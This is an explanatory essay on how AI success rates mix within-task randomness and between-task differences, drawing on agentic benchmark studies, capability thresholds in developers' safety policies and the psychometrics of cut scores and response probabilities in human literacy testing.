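# Randomness within a task and differences between tasks in AI success rates

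## What are the two kinds of variation behind one success rate?

Developers and outside evaluators measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. They usually report the result as a percentage, called the success rate. A model that completes 67 of 100 tasks has a success rate of 67 per cent.

A 67% success rate on 100 tasks that are supposed to be equally hard fits at least two quite different models. One has about a two-in-three chance on every task, so a second attempt at the same 100 tasks would give a different list of successes. This variation between attempts at the same task is called within-task randomness. Another model succeeds on 67 of the tasks every time and never on the other 33. Its results vary only from task to task, which is called between-task heterogeneity. Real models show a mixture of the two,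 and the success rate alone doesn't show the proportions.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours more likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

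Setting a model's temperature to zero often doesn't make its output repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to the way servers process several users' requests together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. How busy the server is determines the number of requests in a batch, which affects the order of addition, so the variation is effectively random to the user. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

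Much current testing concerns agents, meaning models joined to software (a scaffold) that lets them run commands, read the results and carry on. Small differences between attempts can grow as an agent works. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and went on to different strategies. At temperature zero, one agent built on the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of the tasks on different passes through the benchmark, although neither the agent nor the tasks had changed.

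The computing environment also affects success rates. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing a large set of software packages. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out before the model has written any of its solution. Across a whole benchmark, the same model's success rate differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and loosest memory and processor limits. Anthropic's engineers also noticed success rates drifting with the time of day, probably because response times vary with traffic, though they had not measured this formally.

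### Tasks, runs and difficulty

A task here means one fixed problem with fixed instructions, environment and scoring. The memory limit is part of the environment, so the same problem under a tighter limit is a different task. A brief server slowdown that leaves all the limits unchanged is part of the randomness within a task.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which METR would treat as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

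A run is one independent attempt by a model at a task, with no memory of earlier attempts. METR normally does six runs per task. Independent attempts are easy to arrange for a model but nearly impossible for a person, because people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

Nominal difficulty is the difficulty testers assign to a task using human data. On a school test, it may be the item's place on the test's scale. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a two-hour task is one that took successful professionals about two hours. METR suspects that its times run high because the people it hires know less about a task's background than someone who does that work every day.

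Two tasks can have the same nominal difficulty, measured by how long they take people, and still differ greatly in difficulty for a model. One four-hour task may consist of long but routine programming, while another may depend on a single awkward idea. The definition of between-task heterogeneity includes the words "of the same nominal difficulty" because we already expect a model to do better on five-minute tasks than on five-hour ones. Human completion times don't predict the variation that remains among tasks that all took people five hours.

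### One number per task, and their average

The per-task success rate, written p_i, is the probability that a given model succeeds in one run on task number i. It belongs to the model together with its settings, since a change of temperature can change it. The average success rate, written μ, is the mean of the per-task rates over a set of N tasks:

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

One can also take the mean over the whole population of tasks from which the N tasks are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating benchmark questions as draws from a large unseen pool, because readers of a score mostly care about the underlying skill, not those particular questions.

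Miller splits the score on each question into a mean and a random part that averages out to zero. For a task scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is p_i. So if p_i is 0.67, the random part is +0.33 in the runs that succeed and −0.67 in the runs that fail. If p_i is 1 or 0 there is no random part at all. Within-task randomness is the variation in that random part, and between-task heterogeneity is the variation in the p_i themselves. (The two add up to the total variance of the outcomes, by a formula that belongs with the methods for measuring them.)

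An example from Miller shows how easily one kind of variation can turn into the other. A model answers a set of true/false questions with a single token each, and its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If the temperature is then set to zero, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below. The average stays at 50 per cent, but all of the randomness within questions has become difference between questions.

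### Two models with the same score

Imagine 100 tasks of equal nominal difficulty, each of which takes a human expert four hours, and two models.

Model A succeeds in 67 per cent of its runs on every task, so p_i is always 0.67. Model B succeeds in every run on 67 of the tasks and in none on the other 33, so p_i is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Both models have an average success rate μ of 0.67.

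With one run per task, model B scores 67. Model A's expected score is also 67, but its actual score varies by chance and will usually fall between 58 and 76. An evaluator who has only one score can't see that spread. If model A scores 70, its result looks the same as that of a model that always solves 70 of the tasks and never solves the other 30. Each task has produced only one success or failure, and a single success is compatible with a p_i of 1, 0.67 or 0.2.

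Now give each model a second run on the same 100 tasks and compare the results task by task.

| Result over two runs | Model A (expected number of tasks) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds both times | 45 | 67 |
| Succeeds once, fails once | 44 | 0 |
| Fails both times | 11 | 33 |

Model B gets the same result both times on every task. Model A gets different results on about 44 of the 100 tasks, because the chance of one success and one failure on a task is 2 × 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.44. The evaluator could tell the models apart with fewer tasks. Model A has a 0.56 chance of matching results on each task, so its chance of matching results on ten tasks in a row is about 3 in 1,000.

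The evaluator has to rerun the same tasks, though, and compare the results task by task. Comparing only the two totals is much weaker, since model A will get the same total twice about 6 per cent of the time by luck. Drawing 100 new tasks and running each once doesn't help at all. If the new tasks come from a large pool of which model B can do 67 per cent, each has a 67 per cent chance of being one it can do, so model B's score will vary from one draw of 100 to the next exactly as model A's does. Wang makes a similar point about a model that answers each true/false question the same way every time and is right on half of them. Its score on 100 freshly drawn questions will still vary by about 5 either way.

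A steady total is also poor evidence for model B. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs of each model on every benchmark, with almost 90 per cent of the results varying by less than one point. This is reassuring about the averages, but model A's score on a test of 5,000 tasks would typically move by only about two-thirds of a point, because so many coin-flips average out. The Jais scores tended to move most on the small benchmarks, as one would expect if chance played a fair part in the results.

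Some real models differ in this way. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in commercial web applications, includes a case in which Opus and Qwen both scored 0.80 in their best run, but Qwen did not reach that score in its other runs. Comparing only their best runs would have made the two models look equal.

In practice, evaluators often cannot tell model A from model B because they run each task only once. Bjarnason and colleagues report that most papers on agents give a score from a single run per task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* that one run per problem is not enough to estimate how the variation splits, but two or three give a usable estimate.

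### Thresholds written as success rates

This might not matter much for a casual comparison of products, but it matters more when a decision depends on the success rate. Many AI developers have published safety policies built around capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as levels at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. METR lists twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capability thresholds the most commonly used type of threshold but acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk.

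*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a paper by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, describes one way to measure a capability that a policy describes in words. The method plots a model's success rate against task difficulty. The curve starts near 100 per cent for easy tasks and falls as tasks get harder, until the model almost always fails. Testers choose a success rate in advance, say 10 per cent, and read off the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. Irregular accepts that this discards information, but argues that decisions often need one clear number. Some of the information is already lost before that step, because the curve shows only the average over tasks at each difficulty. Models A and B would therefore sit at the same point on it.

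In the February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic described one of its thresholds for autonomous work as the ability to "reliably complete a majority of tasks" that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. It tested for this by requiring a pass rate above 50 per cent on 45 hard software problems, averaged over ten trials, which put the threshold at 22.5 problems. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 21.7, below the threshold.

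But "reliably complete a majority" means that most of the p_i are high, whereas the test measures their average, μ. A model with a 52 per cent chance on each of the 45 problems would average 23.4 successes and pass the threshold without solving any problem reliably. A model that succeeded nine times in ten on 24 problems and never on the other 21 would reliably complete a majority, yet average 21.6, just below the threshold. Neither example describes Sonnet 4.6. The results of the ten trials per problem could show which one it more closely resembles, but averaging them discards that information.

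Success rates also underlie the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR's statistics predict that the model will succeed with a stated probability. A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means that the model has a predicted success rate of one half on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

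A 50 per cent success rate could mean that a model succeeds on half of the tasks or in half of its runs at each task. METR says the truth is "somewhere in between". Its example is an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results are some way from model A. They may also be less close to model B than they look, because each task was run only a handful of times. With METR's usual six runs, a model whose true success rate on a task is 90 per cent will succeed in all six more often than not.

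Human testing used percentages like these long before AI evaluation did. Experts who decide how good a test-taker must be to count as "proficient" often use a response probability, which is the chance of answering a question correctly that counts as "likely". One of the values they use is 67 per cent. The same percentages now appear beside capability thresholds for AI. Does 67 per cent in human testing describe a case like model A or one like model B, and does it keep that meaning when applied to AI?

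## How does a human test turn a success probability into a cut score?

To decide who counts as "proficient", testers have to set a cut score, the point on the scale at which a test-taker moves from one performance level to the next. They can't set it from test results alone, because those show how well people did, not how well they ought to do. Testing bodies usually bring together a panel of people who know the subject and the test-takers, and turn the panel's judgement into a score. *Measuring Literacy* (2005), a report on adult literacy tests by a committee of the US National Research Council, cites a 1986 count of 38 methods and variations for doing this. The committee accepts that none yields a "correct" standard.

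In the modified Angoff procedure, a long-established method, panelists imagine a minimally competent test-taker and estimate that person's chance of success on every question. Some critics think this is too mentally demanding. The bookmark method requires only one decision per performance level. Panelists read through a booklet of questions, ordered from easiest to hardest, and mark where the questions become too difficult for the person they have in mind. Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, counts the lighter mental load among the method's strengths but lists how the response probability is chosen and understood as an unresolved issue.

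### Putting the questions in order

Calibration comes first. A large group of people answers the questions, which testers call items, and statisticians fit an item response theory (IRT) model to the results. Such a model gives the probability that a person of a given ability will answer a given item correctly. The simplest version, the one-parameter model, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two more units raise it to 88 per cent.

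The chance of getting an item right rises gradually with ability, so there is no ability at which people suddenly become able to do it. Kolstad's *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* reports that even on the most sharply discriminating of the 165 tasks in a 1992 US literacy survey, anyone who scored between roughly 250 and 350 on the 500-point scale might either succeed or fail. To place an item at one point on the scale, testers have to choose a response probability (RP). With RP67, they place it at the ability where a person has a 67 per cent chance of getting it right.

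Testers then print the booklet, one item to a page, in order of these locations. In the one-parameter model, the order is the same at every RP. The 1992 survey used a more flexible model in which some items' curves rise more steeply than others. These curves can cross, so one item can be harder than another at RP80 but easier at RP50, and testers need a separate booklet for each RP.

### What the panel does

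Panelists receive a written description of each performance level. The one for "basic" prose literacy, for example, might describe someone who can find information in a short, everyday text. Panelists then picture a person who only just fits the description, known as the borderline test-taker. In the written instructions for its 2004 sessions, the National Research Council's committee called this person the "least literate adult who meets your Basic Literacy standard".

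Starting with the easiest item, each panelist considers whether the borderline person would have at least a 67 per cent chance of answering correctly. If so, the panelist turns the page. The panelist places the bookmark on the first item for which the answer is no, then continues through the booklet for the "intermediate" person and then the "advanced" one. The instructions also describe the 67 per cent chance as "67 percent of the time", which could mean one person's repeated attempts or single attempts by many such people.

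Panelists usually work in three rounds, which National Academies Press' *Developing Performance-Level Descriptions and Setting Cut Scores*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes in detail. They place their first bookmarks alone. They then compare placements with the four or so others at their table, discuss the differences and decide again. Before the last round, they learn what share of the population would fall into each level under the current cut scores, so they can check whether these are realistic. Panelists don't have to agree, and the median of their final judgements becomes the recommended cut score.

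### From a bookmark to a score

At no point does a panelist name a score. The testers take the last item before the bookmark and work out the ability at which a person would have exactly the chosen chance of answering it. In the one-parameter model this means setting P equal to RP and solving for θ:

RP / (1 − RP) = exp(θ − b)

θ = b + ln(RP / (1 − RP))

At RP50 the added term is ln 1, or 0, so the cut score equals the item's difficulty. The term is ln 2, or 0.69, at an RP of two thirds, and ln 4, or 1.39, at RP80. A linear formula then converts θ to the test's reporting scale.

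Suppose that the last item before the bookmark has a difficulty of −1, that ability θ is normally distributed in the population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reporting scale is 500 + 50θ. The second and third columns of the table show the effect of changing the RP while the bookmark stays in place.

| RP | Cut score, bookmark unmoved | Population below it | Difficulty of the last item needed for a cut score of 485 |
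|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 16% | −0.31 |
| Two thirds | 485 | 38% | −1.00 |
| 80% | 519 | 65% | −1.69 |

The same bookmark yields three cut scores, and the share of people who fall short ranges from about one in six to nearly two in three. But a consistent panelist would move the bookmark for each criterion. If she pictures a borderline person who would score 485, she should stop much earlier in the booklet under RP80, because that person has an 80 per cent chance of success on fewer items, and go further under RP50. The last column shows where she would have to stop each time to get a cut score of 485.

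Real items shift the same way. One item in the 1992 survey involved writing a short letter about an error on a credit card bill. The National Research Council places it at 246 on the prose scale for RP50, 264 for RP67 and 280 for RP80. The steps are smaller than in the made-up example because this item's curve is fairly steep.

### The dispute over 80 per cent

The 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey divided its scale into five levels. Its first report put about a fifth of American adults in Level 1 for prose and roughly another quarter in Level 2, and described both groups as at risk because of their limited skills. Yet most of these adults said they could read and write English well or very well. In 1994 Sticht and Armstrong suggested that the survey's use of RP80 might explain the mismatch.

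The survey's designers set these levels without a bookmark panel. They ranked the items by their RP80 locations, rated each item's complexity, and put the boundaries where the ratings shifted upwards, which was about every 50 points starting at 225. The choice of RP therefore directly affected the boundaries, with no panelists who might have offset its effect.

Kolstad, who worked at the National Center for Education Statistics, recalculated the boundaries for other RPs while keeping the kinds of task in each level as similar as he could. The top of Level 1 fell from 225 at RP80 to 202 at RP65 and 183 at RP50. For comparison, the standard error of the survey's national average was 0.7 points. The share of adults in Level 1 fell from 20 per cent to 13 and then 9 per cent, while the share in Level 5, the highest, rose from 3 per cent to 12 and then 24 per cent. These shares changed only because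 the recalculation moved the score at which adults were described as able to do certain tasks, not because their reading had changed.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, adopted the 80 per cent standard in the early 1980s. A survey of young adults copied it in 1985, and the 1992 adult survey kept it so that its results would be comparable. By then the school assessment was moving to 65 per cent, a number that its technical director, Eugene Johnson, called arbitrary in an internal memo. One of his reasons for preferring 65 per cent came from a writing test. At that standard, the top grade of answer on most of the tasks was already well above the level of the vast majority of pupils, and at 80 per cent the top two grades probably would have been. After the school assessment changed, the adult survey's standard was stricter than the one used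 for children.

The survey's analysts also chose RP80 because they wanted "able to do" to mean mastery, and thought that someone with an even chance of success hadn't shown it. Kolstad accepts that mastery needs something well above 50 per cent, but points out that 70, 75 or 85 would fit the argument equally well and give very different results. A high RP also means that many people below the cut score could often do the task. And someone who wanted to report what adults *can't* do could use the same reasoning to defend an RP of 20 per cent, which would put only 5 per cent of adults in Level 1. He finds the comparability argument weaker, because analysts apply the RP only when interpreting the data and could have reanalysed the 1985 results with a different one.

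The levels also encouraged a misreading. The National Research Council calculated that 55 per cent of people in Level 2 could write the credit card letter, but putting the letter in Level 3 at RP80 suggested that they couldn't. The committee recommended that future reports show the chance of success at every level. It also complained that the survey's technical manual gave no sign that anyone had properly considered an alternative to 80 per cent.

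### Three instructions, one test

The same committee had to recommend new levels and used the bookmark method, which let it test whether panelists compensate for the RP as they should. In July 2004 it brought together 42 people who worked in adult education and seated them at nine tables. Three tables used RP50, three used RP67 and three used RP80, each with matching instructions and booklets. Organisers told the panelists not to discuss the instructions with other tables. Each table judged two of the survey's three areas: prose, documents such as forms and timetables, and quantitative tasks.

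If panelists adjusted fully, the three groups would place their bookmarks differently but arrive at the same cut scores. The table gives the median cut scores after the final round, with median bookmark positions in brackets.

| Area and level | RP50 | RP67 | RP80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, basic | 205.5 (8) | 211 (6) | 226 (6) |
| Prose, intermediate | 277 (23.5) | 270 (20) | 289 (20) |
| Prose, advanced | 351.5 (36.5) | 336 (33) | 362 (32) |
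| Document, basic | 191 (23) | 189 (12.5) | 213 (13) |
| Document, intermediate | 213.5 (54) | 255 (51) | 263.5 (43.5) |
| Document, advanced | 305 (68) | 343.5 (70.5) | 330 (64) |
| Quantitative, basic | 235 (11) | 244 (10.5) | 283 (14) |
| Quantitative, intermediate | 284 (26) | 307 (25) | 349 (30) |
| Quantitative, advanced | 323 (39) | 351.5 (38) | 389 (39) |

In all nine rows, RP80 gave a higher cut score than RP50. The prose panels came closest to full adjustment, and for two of the three prose levels the RP50 groups overshot the RP67 groups. The quantitative panels did worst. For the intermediate level, the RP80 groups placed their bookmarks later than the RP50 groups, when they should have placed them earlier. Their cut score would have put 89 per cent of adults below intermediate, compared with 52 per cent under RP50.

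Each figure comes from only eight to ten panelists, so no single row is very reliable. Panelists at the same table also influence each other, so the committee ran its main statistical tests on the 252 judgements from the first round, before any discussion of placements. The National Research Council reports that panelists with RP80 placed their bookmarks about two items earlier than those with RP50, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.075). Each extra percentage point of RP raised the cut score by 1.33 points (p < 0.001), or 40 points from RP50 to RP80. By Kolstad's figures, the same change in RP shifts an average prose task by 44 points. This suggests that the panelists offset very little of the change, though the comparison is rough because the 40 points cover all three areas.

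Part of the mismatch may come from gaps between items. With RP67, moving a basic prose bookmark from item 6 to item 7 raised the cut score from 211 to 225, so even a perfectly consistent panelist might miss by several points. But the RP80 groups could have come close to 211, since a bookmark on item 3 of their booklet gave 208. Only one of the nine panelists placed it there, in the first round, and then moved to item 5 and later item 6 in the following rounds, like most of the others.

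The panelists did seem to grasp the idea. In a follow-up questionnaire, 27 of 37 correctly identified which way they would have moved their bookmarks under a different RP. Knowing how far to move them is much harder. To adjust exactly, a panelist would need to know how quickly a borderline reader's chances fall from one item to the next, and ordinary teaching experience provides little of that information.

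A later experiment, *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, tested the same thing by randomly assigning content experts to RP67 or RP80. The two groups produced substantially different cut scores. The researchers concluded that this result calls into question whether experts can judge as consistently as the method requires. *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* found a related problem when experts received booklets of different difficulty. Their cut scores differed systematically, although they should have been the same because the experts were imagining the same person. One possible explanation for both findings is that panelists place the bookmark partly according to how far through the booklet they are. In the 2004 sessions, the median bookmark for intermediate prose was on item 20 under both RP67 and RP80.

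### The case for two thirds

The choice of RP affects the result, so testers need a reason for their choice. They usually use 67 per cent, which the method's developers recommend. In *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency*, a typical example, a panel of eleven used 67 per cent with a booklet ordered by a one-parameter model.

Some of the reasons for using RP67 are practical. The developers argue that "two times out of three" is easier to imagine than something like 57.3 per cent, and panelists in 2004 found RP50 hard to apply. On statistical grounds alone, RP50 is better, because item locations become less certain as the RP rises above one half. For the credit card letter, the range of uncertainty was 3 points wide at RP50, 4 at RP67 and 5 at RP80. The committee called 67 per cent a useful compromise between precision and the everyday idea of mastery.

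There is also a mathematical argument, due to Huynh. An item's information measures how precisely the answers to it locate a person on the ability scale. In the one-parameter model it is P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. Huynh divided this into a part that comes from correct answers and a part that comes from incorrect ones. Correct answers occur with probability P, so their part is

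P × P(1 − P) = P²(1 − P)

The slope of this expression is 2P − 3P², which is zero when P = 2/3. So correct answers contribute the most information at the ability where a person has a two-in-three chance of answering correctly. (The figure is 74 per cent for multiple-choice items, where guessing helps.) On this view, an item best represents what people *can* do at its RP67 location.

Baldwin (2018), in *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67*, challenges this reasoning and how defenders of the bookmark method use it. He says they respond to the evidence that panelists don't adjust by recommending an RP of 67 per cent, and that the claim about maximum information is crucial to their case. He takes the failure to adjust as a sign that panelists aren't doing the task the method assigns them, which is a problem at any RP.

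The algebra gives some reason to doubt the two-thirds criterion. In this model, the information in a correct answer is P(1 − P), the same as in an incorrect one, and it peaks when P is one half. The peak moves to two thirds only when this information is multiplied by the probability of a correct answer. The same calculation for incorrect answers peaks at one third, so someone who cared mainly about what people can't do could use it to defend RP33. Kolstad also observes that maximising an item's total information would point to an RP nearer 50 per cent.

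Even if all this could be answered, it's hard to see how it would help the panelists. Huynh's result concerns how much an answer reveals about a test-taker, whereas a bookmark depends on whether a panelist can judge a borderline person's chances. The fact that 67 per cent maximises a formula doesn't help a panelist tell a 67 per cent chance from an 80 per cent chance.

### Why the missing adjustment matters

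The RP should work like a unit of length. A table is equally long in feet and in metres because the number changes to make up for the unit. In the bookmark method, panelists have to move the bookmark to make up for a change in the RP. If they do, the choice of 50, 67 or 80 is a harmless convention. If they put the bookmark on the same item whatever the RP, the cut score changes with the RP, roughly as a recorded length would change if someone wrote down "6" whether the ruler showed feet or metres.

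The committee relied on this idea when it chose 67 per cent for its final recommendations. It expected complaints that moving from RP80 to RP67 would lower the standard, and called this a misunderstanding. The test and people's skills stay the same, so in principle the RP should not affect how many people land in each level. The National Academies Press chapter acknowledges some differences in the committee's own comparison. For intermediate quantitative literacy, 89 per cent of adults fell short under RP80 and 68 per cent under RP67, a gap of 21 percentage points. The complaint would be a misunderstanding if panelists had adjusted for the change in RP, but they mostly did not.

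The committee quotes, with some sympathy, the method's developers' argument that a panelist's poor grasp of the response probability (RP) no more invalidates a cut score than a poor grasp of item response theory invalidates someone's reading of a test score. But a person who reads a test score did not help produce it, whereas a bookmark cut score comes entirely from panelists' judgements and the RP. If panelists don't adjust their judgements to the RP, whoever chooses the RP sets part of the standard.

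Using 67 per cent for every panel makes the panels comparable, but it doesn't establish whether the panelists would endorse the resulting cut score. To check that, the committee looked at outside evidence. It compared the test scores of adults who had no high school education with those of adults who had some, and the scores of people who said they read badly with those of people who said they read well. Averaging the midpoints between these groups suggested cut scores for the basic level of about 207 for prose, 205 for documents and 210 for quantitative tasks. The RP67 judgements from July, combined with those of a second panel in September, gave 211, 203 and 244. The two sets of cut scores are close for prose and documents, though the committee chose which groups to compare. They differ by 34 points for quantitative tasks, where the July cut scores had depended most on the RP.

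## In a human test, what is the probability a probability of?

An adult who scores 264 on the prose scale of the 1992 literacy survey has a 67 per cent chance of writing the credit card letter correctly. But she writes the letter only once, so it isn't obvious what the 67 per cent is a percentage of.

Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, distinguished two answers. On the "stochastic subject" reading, if an adult who scores 264 could attempt the letter many times, starting afresh each time, she would get it right in 67 per cent of the attempts. On the "random sampling" reading, 67 per cent of all the adults who score 264 write the letter correctly, so one picked at random has a 67 per cent chance of being someone who succeeds, even if each of them is certain to succeed or certain to fail.

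*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the difference with an imaginary man called John. His intelligence is two standard deviations below the average, and the statistical model gives him a 0.70 chance of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. On the stochastic subject reading, John himself would get the sum right seven times in ten. On the random sampling reading, 70 per cent of people with John's intelligence always get it right and 30 per cent always get it wrong, and we can't tell from the model which group John is in.

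### A chance within the person

According to *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), the Danish statistician Georg Rasch was the first to adopt the stochastic subject reading. Psychometricians (specialists in mental measurement) name the one-parameter model after him. His paper *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* begins by giving each encounter between a person and an item its own probability of a correct answer.

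Rasch wanted to describe a person without reference to other people. Traditional statistics about a test, such as its reliability, change with the population that takes it. In his model, the odds of a correct answer are the person's ability multiplied by the item's easiness, with no term for the population. Taking logarithms turns this product into the difference θ − b in the formula for the one-parameter model. Suppose one person's ability is 2 and another's is 1. If exactly one of them gets an item right, there is a two-in-three chance that the person with ability 2 did, however hard the item is.

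Everyday experience also suggests that the same person's results vary. Sijtsma and Junker (2006) say that physical and mental well-being and the conditions in the room could raise or lower someone's score if the same test were repeated. In some experiments on perception, people judge the same stimulus a great many times. Rasch points out that experimenters can then estimate each person's chance directly, provided the repetitions don't affect the judgements.

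Rasch said he had "taken no sides" on whether answers to an intelligence test can ultimately be explained in causal terms. He compared his model with thermodynamics, where a statistical description can be useful even to someone who believes that every event has a cause. So although his model gives each person a probability, it is little evidence that people's answers are really random.

### Wiping Mr Brown's memory

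If a person's chance of success is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, the attempts have to be independent. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn, get tired and become familiar with the test. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed a thought experiment in 1959 to get around this problem, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick took it up in their 1968 textbook, *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*.

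In a thought experiment, a questioner repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations and "washes his brains" after each answer. Mr Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. The proportion of favourable answers over many rounds gives his probability of a favourable answer. Lord and Novick define a person's "true score" on a test in the same way, as the average score they would get over infinitely many sittings if they remembered none of the earlier ones. The score from one actual sitting is the true score plus a random error that averages zero.

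Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, contrast the brainwashing of Mr Brown between tests with the thought experiments of physics. Galileo imagined a heavy object tied to a light one in order to refute Aristotle's theory of falling bodies. Brainwashing Mr Brown gives the word "probability" something to refer to, without refuting or supporting anything. They argue that researchers in medicine and economics rely on the same device, without saying so, whenever they talk about what would happen in the long run. In his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom describes first meeting the device as a student, when it seemed to him "almost like a magic trick". The lecturer said he would brainwash people between tests, averaged over the imaginary repetitions, and after a few more steps no longer had to mention the repetitions.

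One difficulty is deciding what to reset besides Mr Brown's memory. If he goes back to exactly the same state each time, with the same headache and the same thoughts, he may well give the same answer. If the rounds fall on different days, his answers will vary with the conditions on each day. His probability therefore depends on which conditions the questioner allows to change, and "repeated attempts" doesn't specify them.

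### A chance among people

Holland preferred the random sampling reading, although he called his paper "a decidedly one-sided view" and hoped it would stir up controversy. According to Chen and colleagues, he found strengths and weaknesses in both readings, but sampling people may be the firmer basis for statistical inference.

The random sampling reading is attractive because surveys do sample people. The share of adults at a given ability who can write the letter is a fact about actual adults, and nobody has to imagine wiping their memories to define it. This reading also simplifies estimation. On the stochastic subject reading, each person's ability is a separate unknown, so a survey of 10,000 adults has 10,000 abilities to estimate, and every extra adult adds another. On the random sampling reading, statisticians estimate how ability is spread through the population, and extra adults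 improve that estimate. Chen and colleagues note that the two approaches give similar estimates when the numbers of people and items are both very large.

The random sampling reading also seems more natural for some items. With 2 + 2, it is more plausible that some adults know the answer and others don't than that any one adult gets it right seven times in ten. Van der Linden (1979), in *Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty*, connects fixed answers with all-or-none learning, in which a student who has passed a certain point always gets the item right, and answers that vary by chance with gradual improvement. Even all-or-none models include some chance, since their designers add corrections for guessing and forgetting.

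Even if each person's answers are fixed, the success rate on an item rises gradually with measured ability, because people with the same score differ in ways that the score leaves out. Van der Linden shows that the rate would jump from 0 to 100 per cent at some level of ability if "ability" covered everything about a person that bears on the answer. A single number on a literacy scale covers much less than that. Of two adults who both score 264, one may have disputed a bill before and the other may never have seen one.

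### Why test results don't settle it

In an ordinary test, each person answers each item once. Suppose 100 people have the same ability, and at this ability the chance of success is 70 per cent on one item and 50 per cent on another. On the stochastic subject reading, each person has a 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 chance of getting both right, so we expect about 35 people to do so. We also expect about 35 to get only the first right, 15 only the second and 15 neither.

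Now suppose that everyone's answers are fixed. In the population from which the 100 people are drawn, 35 per cent always get both items right, 35 per cent always get only the first, 15 per cent always get only the second and 15 per cent always get neither. The expected results are the same as before, and so is how they would vary from one sample of 100 people to the next. The same construction works with 40 items, although there are many more patterns of answers. With only one answer per person per item, more people or better statistics can't distinguish the two cases.

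A good fit between the model and the data doesn't help either. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration by Wood, who had people toss coins and treated the results as answers to test items. The results fit Rasch's model perfectly, although no ability was involved. One could extend the demonstration by giving each person an envelope of coins that had been tossed and glued down the day before. Each person would then find the same heads and tails however often they looked, but the data would still have the same statistical pattern.

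Asking people the same question twice should separate the readings. If a person's chance of one answer is P and the two occasions are independent, the chance of giving different answers is 2P(1 − P). Ferrando, Lorenzo and Molina (2001) use this formula for personality questionnaires in *Response Stability in Personality Measurement*. With P = 0.70 it gives 42 per cent, whereas people with fixed answers would never change them. But Ferrando and colleagues have to assume that the trait is stable and that enough time passes for people to forget their first answers. These assumptions are harder to satisfy together when the test measures a skill. Soon after the first sitting, people still remember the questions. Rasch reports that results on his intelligence tests usually improved somewhat on a second sitting, and he was almost certain that people would recognise several questions after a few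 repetitions. After a year they may have forgotten the questions, but they may also read better or worse than before, so a different answer could come from a change in their ability.

### When a group's percentage holds for each member

The two readings would coincide if everyone of a given ability had the same chance of success, an assumption psychometricians call local homogeneity. If it holds and 70 per cent of people of John's ability succeed, then John would also succeed in 70 per cent of his own attempts.

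Without it, very different groups can produce the same percentage. The table shows three groups of people who all have John's ability. Its last column gives the share who would change their answer if testers could wipe their memories and ask again.

| Chances within the group | Correct answers | Changed answers after a memory wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 0.70 chance | 70% | 42% |
| Half have a 0.90 chance, half have 0.50 | 70% | 34% |
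| 70% always succeed, 30% always fail | 70% | 0% |

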